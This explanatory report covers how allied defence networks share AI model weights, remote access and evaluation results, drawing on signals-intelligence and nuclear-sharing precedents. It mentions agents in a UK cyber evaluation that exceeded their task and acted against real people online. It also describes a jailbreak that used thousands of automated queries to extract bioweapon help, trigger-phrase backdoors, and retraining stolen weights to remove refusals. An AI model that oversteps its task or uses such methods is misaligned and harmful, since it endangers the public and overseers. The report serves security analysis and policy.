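# Securing AI model weights and evaluation results shared between allied defence networks

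## What allies share and who controls it

Allied governments have shared intercepted communications, weapon designs and aircraft software for decades. They now also want to run the same advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models on their defence networks, and to test those models together before soldiers and analysts rely on them. Private companies, mostly American, build most of these models. An ally that wants one has to deal with the company, the company's home government, and security rules written mainly for other kinds of secrets.

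Allied demand for the most capable AI models is pressing. In June 2026, American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand officials jointly warned that the newest models would greatly strengthen offensive hacking, according to Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026). That month Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said that drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity already use the most capable models. The technology news site The Next Web pointed out that Britain has no such model of its own.

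### Weights, access, evaluations and findings

A model's weights are a file of learned numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, which takes a great deal of computing and data. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model and alter it. An organisation or government that keeps a copy on its own machines is a host. An ally might want to be a host so that it could run the model on a network with no outside connection, train it further on secret data that it would never send to a company, and keep using it if the developer (the company that built the model) cut off service.

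With remote access, the ally uses the model over a network while the weights stay with the developer or another host. This is quick to arrange and leaves the ally no file to guard, but the ally depends on the host's machines and goodwill. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three levels of access. A tester with black-box access can send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and sometimes the ability to train it further. White-box access covers everything, including the weights.

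An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as help with a chemical weapon. Others look for deception or sabotage by the model, or test its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving harmful help. The result is often a short statement. In April 2026, for example, Britain's testing institute found that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network in three out of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Few governments can run a test like that. After this one, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work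 with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

A red-team finding is narrower than an evaluation report. It describes a specific weakness found by people trying to make the model fail or cause harm. In an example from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), experts asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions, and it eventually complied. The newspaper agreed not to name the system. An evaluation report might record only that determined users can break the model's refusals, whereas the finding includes the method. An ally wants that detail so it can check whether its own version has the same weakness, and block the method or delay using the model.

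### What a thief gains

An adversary who steals a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Those models are now old, but the gap between the two costs explains why weights are worth stealing. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which RAND notes the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

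A thief who takes the weights also escapes the developer's filters and monitoring, which run on the developer's own servers. The refusals trained into the model remain in the stolen copy, but someone who can alter the weights can train them away. An adversary with the same model that allied forces use can also test attacks on it in private, as often as it likes, until one works.

A leaked red-team finding is much smaller than a set of model weights, perhaps a page of text, and an adversary can exploit it without stealing anything else. If the public version of the model has the same weakness, an ordinary account may be enough. The developer can limit the damage by retraining the model or adding a filter, after which the finding loses most of its value. But a fix to the developer's own service doesn't protect a copy on an isolated military network until somebody transfers it there, and it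 never reaches a stolen copy.

The theft of a file is also irreversible. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the thief can make further copies within hours. Even a friendly government that returns or deletes its copy cannot prove that no other exists. RAND, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, knew of one leading model that had leaked permanently, and perhaps a second. The weights of leading models run to terabytes, which RAND argues makes unauthorised copying easier to spot. This protection is modest, since a pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes.

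Remote access differs in this respect because the host can end it immediately. In June 2026, Anthropic responded to an American export directive by switching off two models for all users worldwide.

### Three gates

Before weights, access or findings can pass to an ally, they may have to clear three separate legal gates.

Governments classify information by the damage its disclosure would do, and the classification determines who may see it. A commercial model is normally unclassified at first, but its test results may become classified, particularly if the testers drew on secret intelligence or tried the model against a real defence system. To give classified information to another country, officials must make a foreign disclosure decision, a ruling that a named government may receive specified material. Under originator control, the recipient must then get the agreement of whoever supplied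 the information before passing it to anyone else.

Export control covers goods, software and technology, whether or not they are secret. A company needs a licence from its government to send a controlled item abroad. The law can also treat a release inside the country as an export. If an American developer shows controlled technology to a British engineer in California, that is a "deemed export" to Britain.

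Clearance concerns the individual. It is a government's decision that a person may see information up to a given classification.

Meeting one access requirement does not satisfy the others. A British tester with the highest clearance is still a foreign national under American export law. An American engineer without clearance may work on the weights every day without being allowed to read a classified report on the model's capabilities.

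### The companies, the testers and the alliances

Developers own the weights and hold the first copies. Five of them have testing agreements with CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, as MeriTalk reported, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see the full extent of a dangerous ability, and those versions would also be more useful to a thief.

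By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as the federal government had begun to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts called the change in wording more aspirational than accurate. The agreements and most of the published work still use the old abbreviation. The centre's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Allies that compare results with the centre are therefore also working with a competitor in setting those standards.

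Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Cabinet Office and exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Hurel and colleagues credit it with assessing 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The two institutes have worked together to look for weaknesses in the same companies' systems and help repair them.

Allies could share model weights and evaluation results through three alliances. The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. AUKUS is the defence technology partnership of Australia, the UK and the US. NATO, the largest, has 32 members, including the US, the UK and Canada but not Australia. Because these memberships only partly overlap, a channel that suits one pair of allies can shut out another. When Mythos appeared, only a few countries, including the UK, could evaluate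 it at first, and *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European frustration at waiting for Washington to decide which countries could do so next.

None of these alliances owns the models its members want, which sets AI apart from most of what allies have shared before. A government that intercepts a message can decide for itself whether to pass it on. Model weights usually belong to a company with trade secrets and investors to protect, and an agreement between two governments does not by itself oblige the company to hand over anything. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make developers share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. The European Union has gone further by giving its AI Office statutory power to require access to general-purpose models,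 though the office acts as a regulator and not as a military partner.

The developer's home government can also limit access. An American executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary preview in which US agencies see the most capable models before any other "trusted partner". According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a classified threshold determines which models qualify, so allies cannot see the rule that puts them behind US agencies. Washington can also ask a company to wait, as it did in September 2026, when UK AISI lost early access to new American models for 17 days. Allies cannot overrule a refusal from either the developer or the American government.

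### More testers, more copies

Each additional copy of the weights could be stolen, and each additional reader of a red-team finding might leak it. But excluding testers is also risky, because a flaw they would have caught stays in the model, and allied forces may then take the model into service.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that each step towards deeper access allows more rigorous evaluation but increases security risk. Testers with black-box access can try only a limited number of inputs and may mistake the cause of what they see. CEPA, an American policy institute, notes that national testing institutes can draw on national security information that the leading developers lack. The foreign team may also be the stronger one. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart, CAISI.

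Testers can cause harm even when nobody steals anything. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

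An invented case makes the trade-off easier to calculate. A developer in country A has trained a model whose weights fill 2 terabytes, or about a trillion numbers at two bytes each. Countries B and C, which are allies of A, both want to test the model before using it in their armed forces. At the start, only the developer hosts the model, and nobody in B or C has permission to see anything.

Suppose each host has a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, and each national test team has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular serious flaw. Both figures are made up, and real ones would be hard to measure. If the hosts' risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n hosts loses the weights is 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ. If the teams' results are also independent, the same formula, with 0.3 in place of 0.02, gives the chance that at least one of n teams finds the flaw.

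| Arrangement | Hosts | Chance of theft in a year | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A tests | 1 | 2% | 30% |
| B and C each receive a copy | 3 | 5.9% | 66% |
| B and C test remotely, each with a 15% chance of success | 1 | 2% | 49% |

Remote testing looks attractive on these numbers because it adds testers without adding hosts. Its appeal depends on the 15 per cent figure, which reflects what B and C cannot see from outside. That figure might rise back towards 30 if they had white-box access over a well-guarded connection, but it could be far lower if they could only send the model questions and read its answers.

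Assuming independence also makes the arrangements with more testers look better than they are. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. Shared tools make results easier to compare, but teams that run the same tests will tend to miss the same flaws, so three teams may find little more than one would. Similarly, if A, B and C all guard their copies with the same product, an attacker who defeats it once may be able to steal the file from any of them. The percentages also give a theft and a missed flaw equal weight, but A, B and C may well disagree about that. A's developer could lose its most valuable asset in a theft, while B and C would be sending the model into the field with any flaw the tests missed.

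## Choosing between weights, remote access and reports

An ally that wants to know what a foreign AI model can do must decide how much access it needs. It could read a report, send test questions for the developer to run, or log in to the model as a customer would. For more access, it could use a version with the safeguards removed, work under supervision at the developer's site, or take a full copy of the weights. With each step up in access, the ally learns more about the model, but more of the developer's property is at risk.

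The options rank differently when the aim is to protect the ally's own secrets. Remote access reveals the ally's questions to the developer, which the ally can avoid by running its own copy of the model.

Negotiators also need to define "access". In August 2026, an official of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, discussed talks with AI companies. Defense One (2026) then pointed out that the term could mean a company-run service, a version inside a government environment, or access for security testing. RUSI likewise found no shared understanding of what counts as "sufficient" access for an outside tester.

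### Reports and tests run by the developer

A written report can range from one sentence to a full record of the testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort such disclosures by depth in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. In the shallowest, a developer only gives its word, as when OpenAI told the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A fuller report gives the method, sample size and margin of error. The fullest includes transcripts of attempts to break the model, which may contain details about particular pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards.

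An ally that receives only a report can't test the model. It can check the report's reasoning, but it can't tell whether the developer reported only its best run or tested only with the safeguards on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a model as the minimum for an audit, because the responses are concrete evidence about that specific system. One advantage of a report is that the ally reveals almost nothing by reading it. The developer can decline to send another report, but it can't take back what the ally has already read.

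An ally can write its own questions and scoring rules and ask the developer to run the test and return the scores. If the developer runs it with and without safeguards, the scores can cover both capability and refusals. But the ally can't follow up on a strange answer, and it has to trust that the developer tested the right model.

Testing this way also gives the developer the whole suite of questions. If the questions later slip into the training data, even by accident, the next model's scores will partly reflect memorised answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leakage in about half of 31 models. A defence ministry's questions can also reveal its concerns. For example, anyone who reads a set of questions about jamming one type of radar can tell that the ministry is concerned about that radar. Either side can cancel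 the test before it starts, but once it has run, the developer still has the questions.

### Remote access, with and without safeguards

With ordinary remote access, testers can choose each question based on the last answer. They have the same access as an adversary with a paid account, so they can test whether the model's safeguards hold. They learn less about its underlying ability, because a useless answer about nerve agents may reflect either a refusal or a lack of knowledge. Charnock and colleagues add that query limits can leave testers with too little data for a statistically sound result.

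A government may not get access to a model any more easily than a company. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to American agencies and Five Eyes allies in April 2026, government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

With remote access, the developer can read the prompts and can change or end the service. Its home government may also order it to stop. A routine update can spoil a comparison, because repeating a test requires the same version of the model. Evaluators are often short of time too. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

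To keep refusals from affecting a test, a developer can offer a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests, and turn off the input and output filters. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access. A dishonest tester, or a thief with a tester's password, could use this version to get help with a cyberattack. Testing it also can't show whether the public version's safeguards work, so an ally that wants to assess both the model's capabilities and its safeguards needs both versions.

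Testers can also use some grey-box tools over the same connection. The developer might return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word or word fragment. Testers can use these to estimate how often a dangerous answer would appear, instead of asking the same question thousands of times. The developer might also allow fine-tuning (further training on data the testers supply), which can bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary questions miss.

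Giving an ally access to log-probabilities and fine-tuning can leak information in both directions. A skilled analyst can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from log-probabilities. The developer can learn what the ally is looking for from the ally's fine-tuning data. That data would also help an adversary who obtained it to bypass the safeguards.

### Supervised work at the owner's site

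Some flaws are very hard to find without access to a model's weights. For example, a saboteur could train a model to write faulty code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Testers who don't know the phrase could question the model for a year without using it. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding such hidden triggers.

White-box access gives testers a better chance of finding problems, but doesn't guarantee that they will. They can read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would alter the output. Gradients let them calculate which changes are most likely to break the model, while black-box testers have to guess. Casper and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that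 white-box access allows stronger attacks and more thorough study of how a model works. Charnock and colleagues cite later experiments in which white-box methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that questioning the model had missed.

A developer can allow all this in its own building without releasing the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, escorts, document reading rooms and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. White-box tools can also work over a network while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In either setting, testers who collect enough activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including its weights. They may also remember design details and unintentionally pass them to the next company whose model they test.

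Visiting testers also reveal their methods, because the developer's staff can watch them work. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most proposals for secure testing protect the model owner's secrets and neglect the tester's. It describes a proposed testing interface under which the owner would have to see and approve all of the tester's code. A company site is also a poor place for an ally's classified data, and testers there can't connect the model to a weapon system at home. The developer can end the visit at any time.

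### A full copy and the Los Alamos delivery

An ally with a full copy of the weights can run every internal test in private, for as long as it likes, and retrain the model on secret data. But a test of the copy doesn't show how well the commercial service is protected unless the developer also supplies its filters and monitoring.

The best-documented physical delivery of model weights was from an American company to an American laboratory. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to install one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived there with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear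 supercomputer* (Keating, 2026). The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado, which was by then on a classified network. Researchers from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. The announcement confirms the installation but not how the weights arrived, so the account of their delivery in briefcases rests on Vox's reporting.

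Moving Venado to the secure network cut off several research projects that had been using it. Vox says this is one big reason the laboratory plans to add two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less classified science. Running a newer AI model on Venado would presumably also require another delivery.

The case shows that a leading developer will let its weights leave its own servers for a sufficiently important customer, but not that it would do so for a foreign one. Los Alamos belongs to the developer's home government, so nobody had to approve an export or a disclosure to another country. Neither the laboratory nor Vox reports whether the scientists may retrain o3 or what happens to the weights when the agreement ends. An ally would want both points in writing, and so would the developer, because it probably couldn't switch off a copy on a closed network from outside.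 It could withhold updates and demand deletion, but it would have to rely on the host to comply.

### NATO's use of OpenAI models

By contrast, NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs the alliance's shared networks, gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. The alliance has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November 2026. Zorz (2026) explains in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, who use it to review code, investigate suspicious activity and test repairs.

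Three hundred billion tokens is roughly 225 billion words, or an average of about 116,000 tokens every second for a month. The figure is a maximum, and Rowan (2026), in *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks*, notes that OpenAI did not specify the period it covers. It includes both input and output text. An AI agent that rereads the same program at every step can use a huge number of tokens on one task, so the figure measures traffic better than useful work. NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, said that studying this usage would help the agency control costs and compare competing products.

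OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, an exercise in offensive cyber operations run by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence. It took place in Tallinn, Estonia, from 2 to 6 November, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). In a new part of the training, participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents and then worked alongside them, with an emphasis on human oversight. An exercise like this can show how an agent behaves in a realistic operation, which a list of test questions may not. But published accounts mention no access to the model's internals, so the exercise was probably a black-box test.

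There is little public evidence about where these models run. In March 2026, when OpenAI was considering a NATO contract, a spokesperson said that the opportunity covered only unclassified networks, according to domain-b's *OpenAI weighing contract to deploy AI on NATO networks, source says*. The spokesperson was correcting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had misspoken, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. The statement was about a possible contract and may not describe the service that NATO was using by November. Also, the users and their data are on the "unclassified network", but the weights could be in a company data centre on another continent.

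Neither Rowan nor Zorz names a data centre or a cloud provider, or mentions any transfer of weights to NATO. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes identity checks, logging and monitoring for Daybreak's commercial security partners, with access to the model staying with the approved partner. This suggests remote access on machines that OpenAI or its suppliers control, but neither NATO nor OpenAI appears to have confirmed it. If access is remote, OpenAI could end the service and NATO would have no copy of the model to fall back on. Techzine expects national governments in Europe to want European servers and an exit strategy before relying on such a service.

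### Does remote access give away the ally's secrets?

One objection to remote access is that the developer can read the ally's prompts. Trask and colleagues confirm that an ordinary connection delivers them to the developer in plain text. The developer can promise not to store them or train on them, but the ally has to trust it to keep that promise. The objection matters most for work like NATO's, where a defender who wants help finding security flaws in a program may have to send the program itself.

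Many evaluations can be written without revealing secrets. Testers can measure whether a model can break into a typical company network without describing a real military one. They can also replace a secret detail with an invented one if the task stays equally difficult. Some questions will still reveal too much, however testers word them.

Trask and colleagues propose running the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Before sending anything, each side gets a signed fingerprint from the chip of the software it is running and checks that this matches the software both have approved. The developer then sends in the weights, and the evaluator sends the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases only overall scores and shuts down. Either side may hide parts of its code from the other, but the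 hidden parts can call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

The idea has moved quickly from trials on public material to tests on private material. UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried an early version with GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had secrets to protect. The run took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). In the 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on part of a private benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute also ran its own private questions about content harmful in Singapore, so a foreign government tested an American company's model while both kept their secrets.

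An ally should still consider whom it is trusting, because the protection could fail if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer worked together, as Trask and colleagues explain. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, which left the chip manufacturers as the main independent safeguard. This may not reassure a government that fears pressure from Washington on American companies, since the leading suppliers of both clouds and chips are American.

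Model size is another limit. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (March 2025) reported that it was unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. The pilot used a lightweight commercial model on a machine with one Nvidia H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The 2-terabyte model in the invented example would need at least 25 such chips just to hold its weights, all working together inside the protected system.

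Hiding prompts also conflicts with the developer's efforts to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* lists "preserving visibility and control in deployment" as one of its five aims. A developer might accept a sealed test that releases only a few scores, but it has more reason to refuse sealed everyday use, where the model could be writing working attack code for someone the developer can't see. Enclaves may therefore resolve the objection for a fixed set of secret questions, but an ally that needs to work privately every day has a stronger case for its own copy of the weights.

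### Matching the arrangement to the need

| Arrangement | What the ally can learn | What stays out of reach | Developer's main risk | Ally's main risk | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written report | What others found | Any check of its own | Published details of flaws | Relying on selective results | Developer can stop future reports |
| Tests run by the developer | Scores on the ally's questions | Follow-up questions, internals | Little beyond the scores | Loss of the whole test suite | Either side, before the run |
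| Ordinary remote access | Whether safeguards stop a normal user | Full capability, internals | Misuse of an account | Exposure of every prompt | Developer or its government |
| Remote access without safeguards | Full extent of a dangerous ability | Strength of the public safeguards, most internals | Theft of an account that gives harmful help | Exposure of every prompt | Developer or its government |
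| Supervised work on site | Internal flaws, effects of fine-tuning | Behaviour on the ally's own networks | Loss of design secrets | Exposure of test methods | Developer or its government |
| Full copy | All of these except the developer's own filters | Developer's filters and monitoring | Theft of the whole model | Responsibility for guarding it, no automatic updates | Ally; developer can only withhold updates and demand deletion |

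Suppose that countries B and C in the invented example want to test the model built in country A for different reasons. B is worried that criminals with ordinary accounts could use the model to attack its ports. It needs ordinary remote access to test the safeguards, and a period with the safeguards removed to learn how much damage the model could do if they failed. C wants to retrain the model on intercepted messages and run it aboard ships with no outside connection, which would require a full copy.

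The earlier figures were a 2 per cent yearly chance of theft for each host, and a 30 per cent chance that each country finds the flaw with full access, or 15 per cent with remote access. If C receives a copy and B tests remotely, there are two hosts, so the yearly chance of a theft is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent. The chance that at least one of the three countries finds the flaw is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.85), or about 58 per cent.

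Suppose instead that B and C send testers to the developer's site, and that the shorter time there cuts each visiting team's chance of finding the flaw from 30 to 25 per cent. The chance that at least one team finds it becomes 1 − (0.7 × 0.75 × 0.75), or about 61 per cent, and the chance of theft stays at 2 per cent because there is still only one host. The chance of finding the flaw is higher than under the other plan as long as each visiting team's chance stays above about 23 per cent. A visit of a few days might not achieve that, so the length of the visit deserves as much negotiation as the depth of access.

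On these figures, the need for testing alone doesn't justify giving C a copy. C has to justify it by what it wants to do at sea, and it could still send testers to the site before asking for the weights. Once C has retrained its copy on intercepted messages, it will need to test again, because retraining can weaken a model's refusals and C's version may have different flaws from those A and B found in the original.

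## Choosing an agreement: lessons from signals intelligence, nuclear weapons and fighter software

Once allies have chosen a form of access, they need an agreement on what each side hands over, what it may hold back and who else may see the material. Britain and the US have negotiated such terms for intercepted communications, nuclear weapon designs and F-35 fighter software. For signals intelligence, the partners share almost everything unless they agree on an exception. For nuclear weapons, they share what serves a stated purpose. F-35 buyers get a working aircraft and can prepare their own data for it, but the US keeps the source code.

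### Signals intelligence: exchange by default

Britain and the US signed their signals intelligence agreement, later known as UKUSA, in March 1946. It grew to include Canada in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. In 2010 it was still the foundation of British-American cooperation on signals intelligence, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

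The NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a draft that the two sides approved on 1 November 1945, contains the main terms. Each party would give the other the products of six kinds of work, including intercepting messages, breaking codes and translating the results. A party needed the other's agreement to withhold a product. It could decide alone to withhold a method, such as a new way to break a cipher, as long as it told the other party and described the method well enough to convey its significance.

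A similar notice rule would be useful for red-team findings. A developer or government might refuse to share a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, but the ally would still learn that someone had defeated them and how serious the result was. The ally could then delay using the model or look for the weakness itself. The rule has a gap, because the party withholding the information judges how much description is enough.

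The 1946 agreement also committed each side to share intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine", according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. Unrequested sharing matters for test results too, because an ally can't ask for a finding it doesn't know exists.

Such free exchange depended on common handling rules, set out in the NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946). Decrypted messages were top secret and carried the code word CREAM, while conclusions drawn from the pattern of radio traffic were secret and carried the code word IVORY. Only people who needed the material for their work could see it, normally after special security enquiries and a briefing on its source. Each country kept a complete list of these people and told the other which departments they worked in and roughly how many there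 were. They had to stay silent indefinitely, even if a newspaper printed the secret. Each country also had to show the other its detailed regulations before issuing them, so a document should have received much the same protection in London as in Washington.

Neither Britain nor the United States could deal with a third party on signals intelligence without the other's consent. This went further than originator control, because it covered a country's own material as well as what it had received. If Britain accepted the same term for AI, it would need American permission to discuss its own test results with France or Japan.

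Canada, Australia and New Zealand ranked between full parties and third parties. The NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a revised version of the pact, required them to follow secrecy rules that Britain and the US had written. They received technical material only if the director of the NSA or of GCHQ, its British counterpart, judged it relevant to their work. The Australian centre in Melbourne had British, Australian and New Zealand staff, and GCHQ controlled its technical work. The junior partners probably gained far more intelligence than they could have collected alone, but they had little say over what they received.

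The agreement both helped and hindered independent checking. Under the 1946 rules, each side routinely sent the other copies of the raw messages it intercepted. When a decrypted message contained information about foreign cipher systems, the other side received the untranslated text as well as any translation, so its linguists could check the translation themselves. Sharing full transcripts and test settings would let allies check an AI evaluation in the same way. But the two agencies also tried to eliminate duplicated work, and where only one of them studied a cipher, nobody else checked its conclusions.

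Allied testing institutes face the same choice. In the invented example, three teams that each have a 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw will find it about 66 per cent of the time if they all look for it. If they divide the work so that only one team looks, that team would have to use the time it saves to make two more independent attempts, each with the same 30 per cent chance, to reach the same figure. A team that repeats its own methods is unlikely to manage that.

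UKUSA also barred each side from giving material to anyone who would exploit it commercially unless the other side consented in that instance. This rule would work badly for AI, because the company that sells a model is usually best able to repair it. If British and American officials used intercepts to discover a weakness in a commercial model, they could not tell the developer until both governments agreed. Under a model-sharing agreement, the governments could consent in advance to disclosure to the developer's security team, while still barring disclosure to its sales staff and competitors.

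### Nuclear weapons: exchange for a purpose

British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then stopped the American government from sharing weapon secrets with any other country. This made Britain's own programme slower and more expensive, but Britain still tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

Congress relaxed the law in 1958, but only for allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, which in practice meant Britain. Britain and the US signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. An ally with its own expertise had something to trade, and the same is likely to be true of AI. Britain can offer the US a testing institute that may have more capacity than the American one, but an ally with no testers would have to offer something else.

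The two governments signed an amended version in July 2024, which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published as *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024). They decide together what information they need to exchange for purposes such as defence planning, training and military reactors. Under a stricter rule for weapon designs, the government that holds the information consults the other, then decides alone whether sharing it is necessary to improve the other's ability to design, develop or make weapons.

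Much of the exchange takes place in joint working groups, where specialists from the British and American weapons laboratories compare their work on a subject such as warhead physics, explosives or computer simulation. Each side can have its calculations and experimental results checked by people who have worked on different warheads for a different employer. This peer review became more important after Britain's last nuclear test in 1991 and America's in 1992, because neither country could then settle a disagreement about a design by testing it. Both governments classify the groups' detailed work, so outsiders can't tell how often a reviewer has caught a serious mistake.

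AI testers can run a model again whenever they disagree, so they depend less on each other's judgement. The working groups are still a useful precedent for white-box testing, because they give a few vetted specialists very detailed information for a defined task. Country B could send three testers to study a model's gradients and training history with the developer's engineers, without B's government needing to hold the weights.

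The agreement also bars each government from passing what it receives to another country without the originator's authorisation. Both governments review any publication that draws on shared information, and these protections continue if the agreement ends. An agreement on model weights would have to require deletion as well, since an ally that kept the file secret could still use it.

The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* states that cooperation has significantly reduced costs for Britain, the junior partner, while Britain keeps an "operationally independent" deterrent. The agreement doesn't provide for the transfer of complete nuclear weapons, so Britain still has to maintain its own warhead programme.

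Several other terms apply equally to both countries but will usually favour whichever one supplies more. The recipient gives up all claims, except contract claims, over the use of what it receives. If it uses shared information to make an invention, it must generally give the supplier its rights to the invention in the supplier's country, though it keeps a free licence for government and mutual defence purposes. The governments settle disagreements by consultation, with no court or arbitrator.

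Suppose country C accepted similar terms for an AI model and then retrained it on intercepted messages. The supplier might have rights to the new version and would certainly want to inspect it, but the retrained weights could reveal some of C's intercepts. C would also have no claim if a hidden flaw in the original model damaged one of its ships. C should therefore negotiate ownership of retrained versions and responsibility for flaws before it accepts the weights.

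The main change in 2024 was to the agreement's duration. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) explains that the provisions on transfers of nuclear material and equipment previously had an end date, most recently 31 December 2024. The governments had recently been renewing them every ten years. The amendment removed the end date, making the whole agreement indefinite, according to the US president's message to Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-156*.

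Seven members of the British Parliament asked for a debate because they believed the extension broke both countries' obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The amendment needed no vote in Britain and would pass unless either house objected by 23 October. Regular renewals had at least given critics a set time to object. Such renewals would be even more useful in an AI agreement, because terms written for one generation of models may not suit the next.

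### Fighter software: a working aircraft without the source code

The F-35 is the closest of the three precedents to a commercial AI model, because an American company, Lockheed Martin, builds it and the US government decides what its allies may have.

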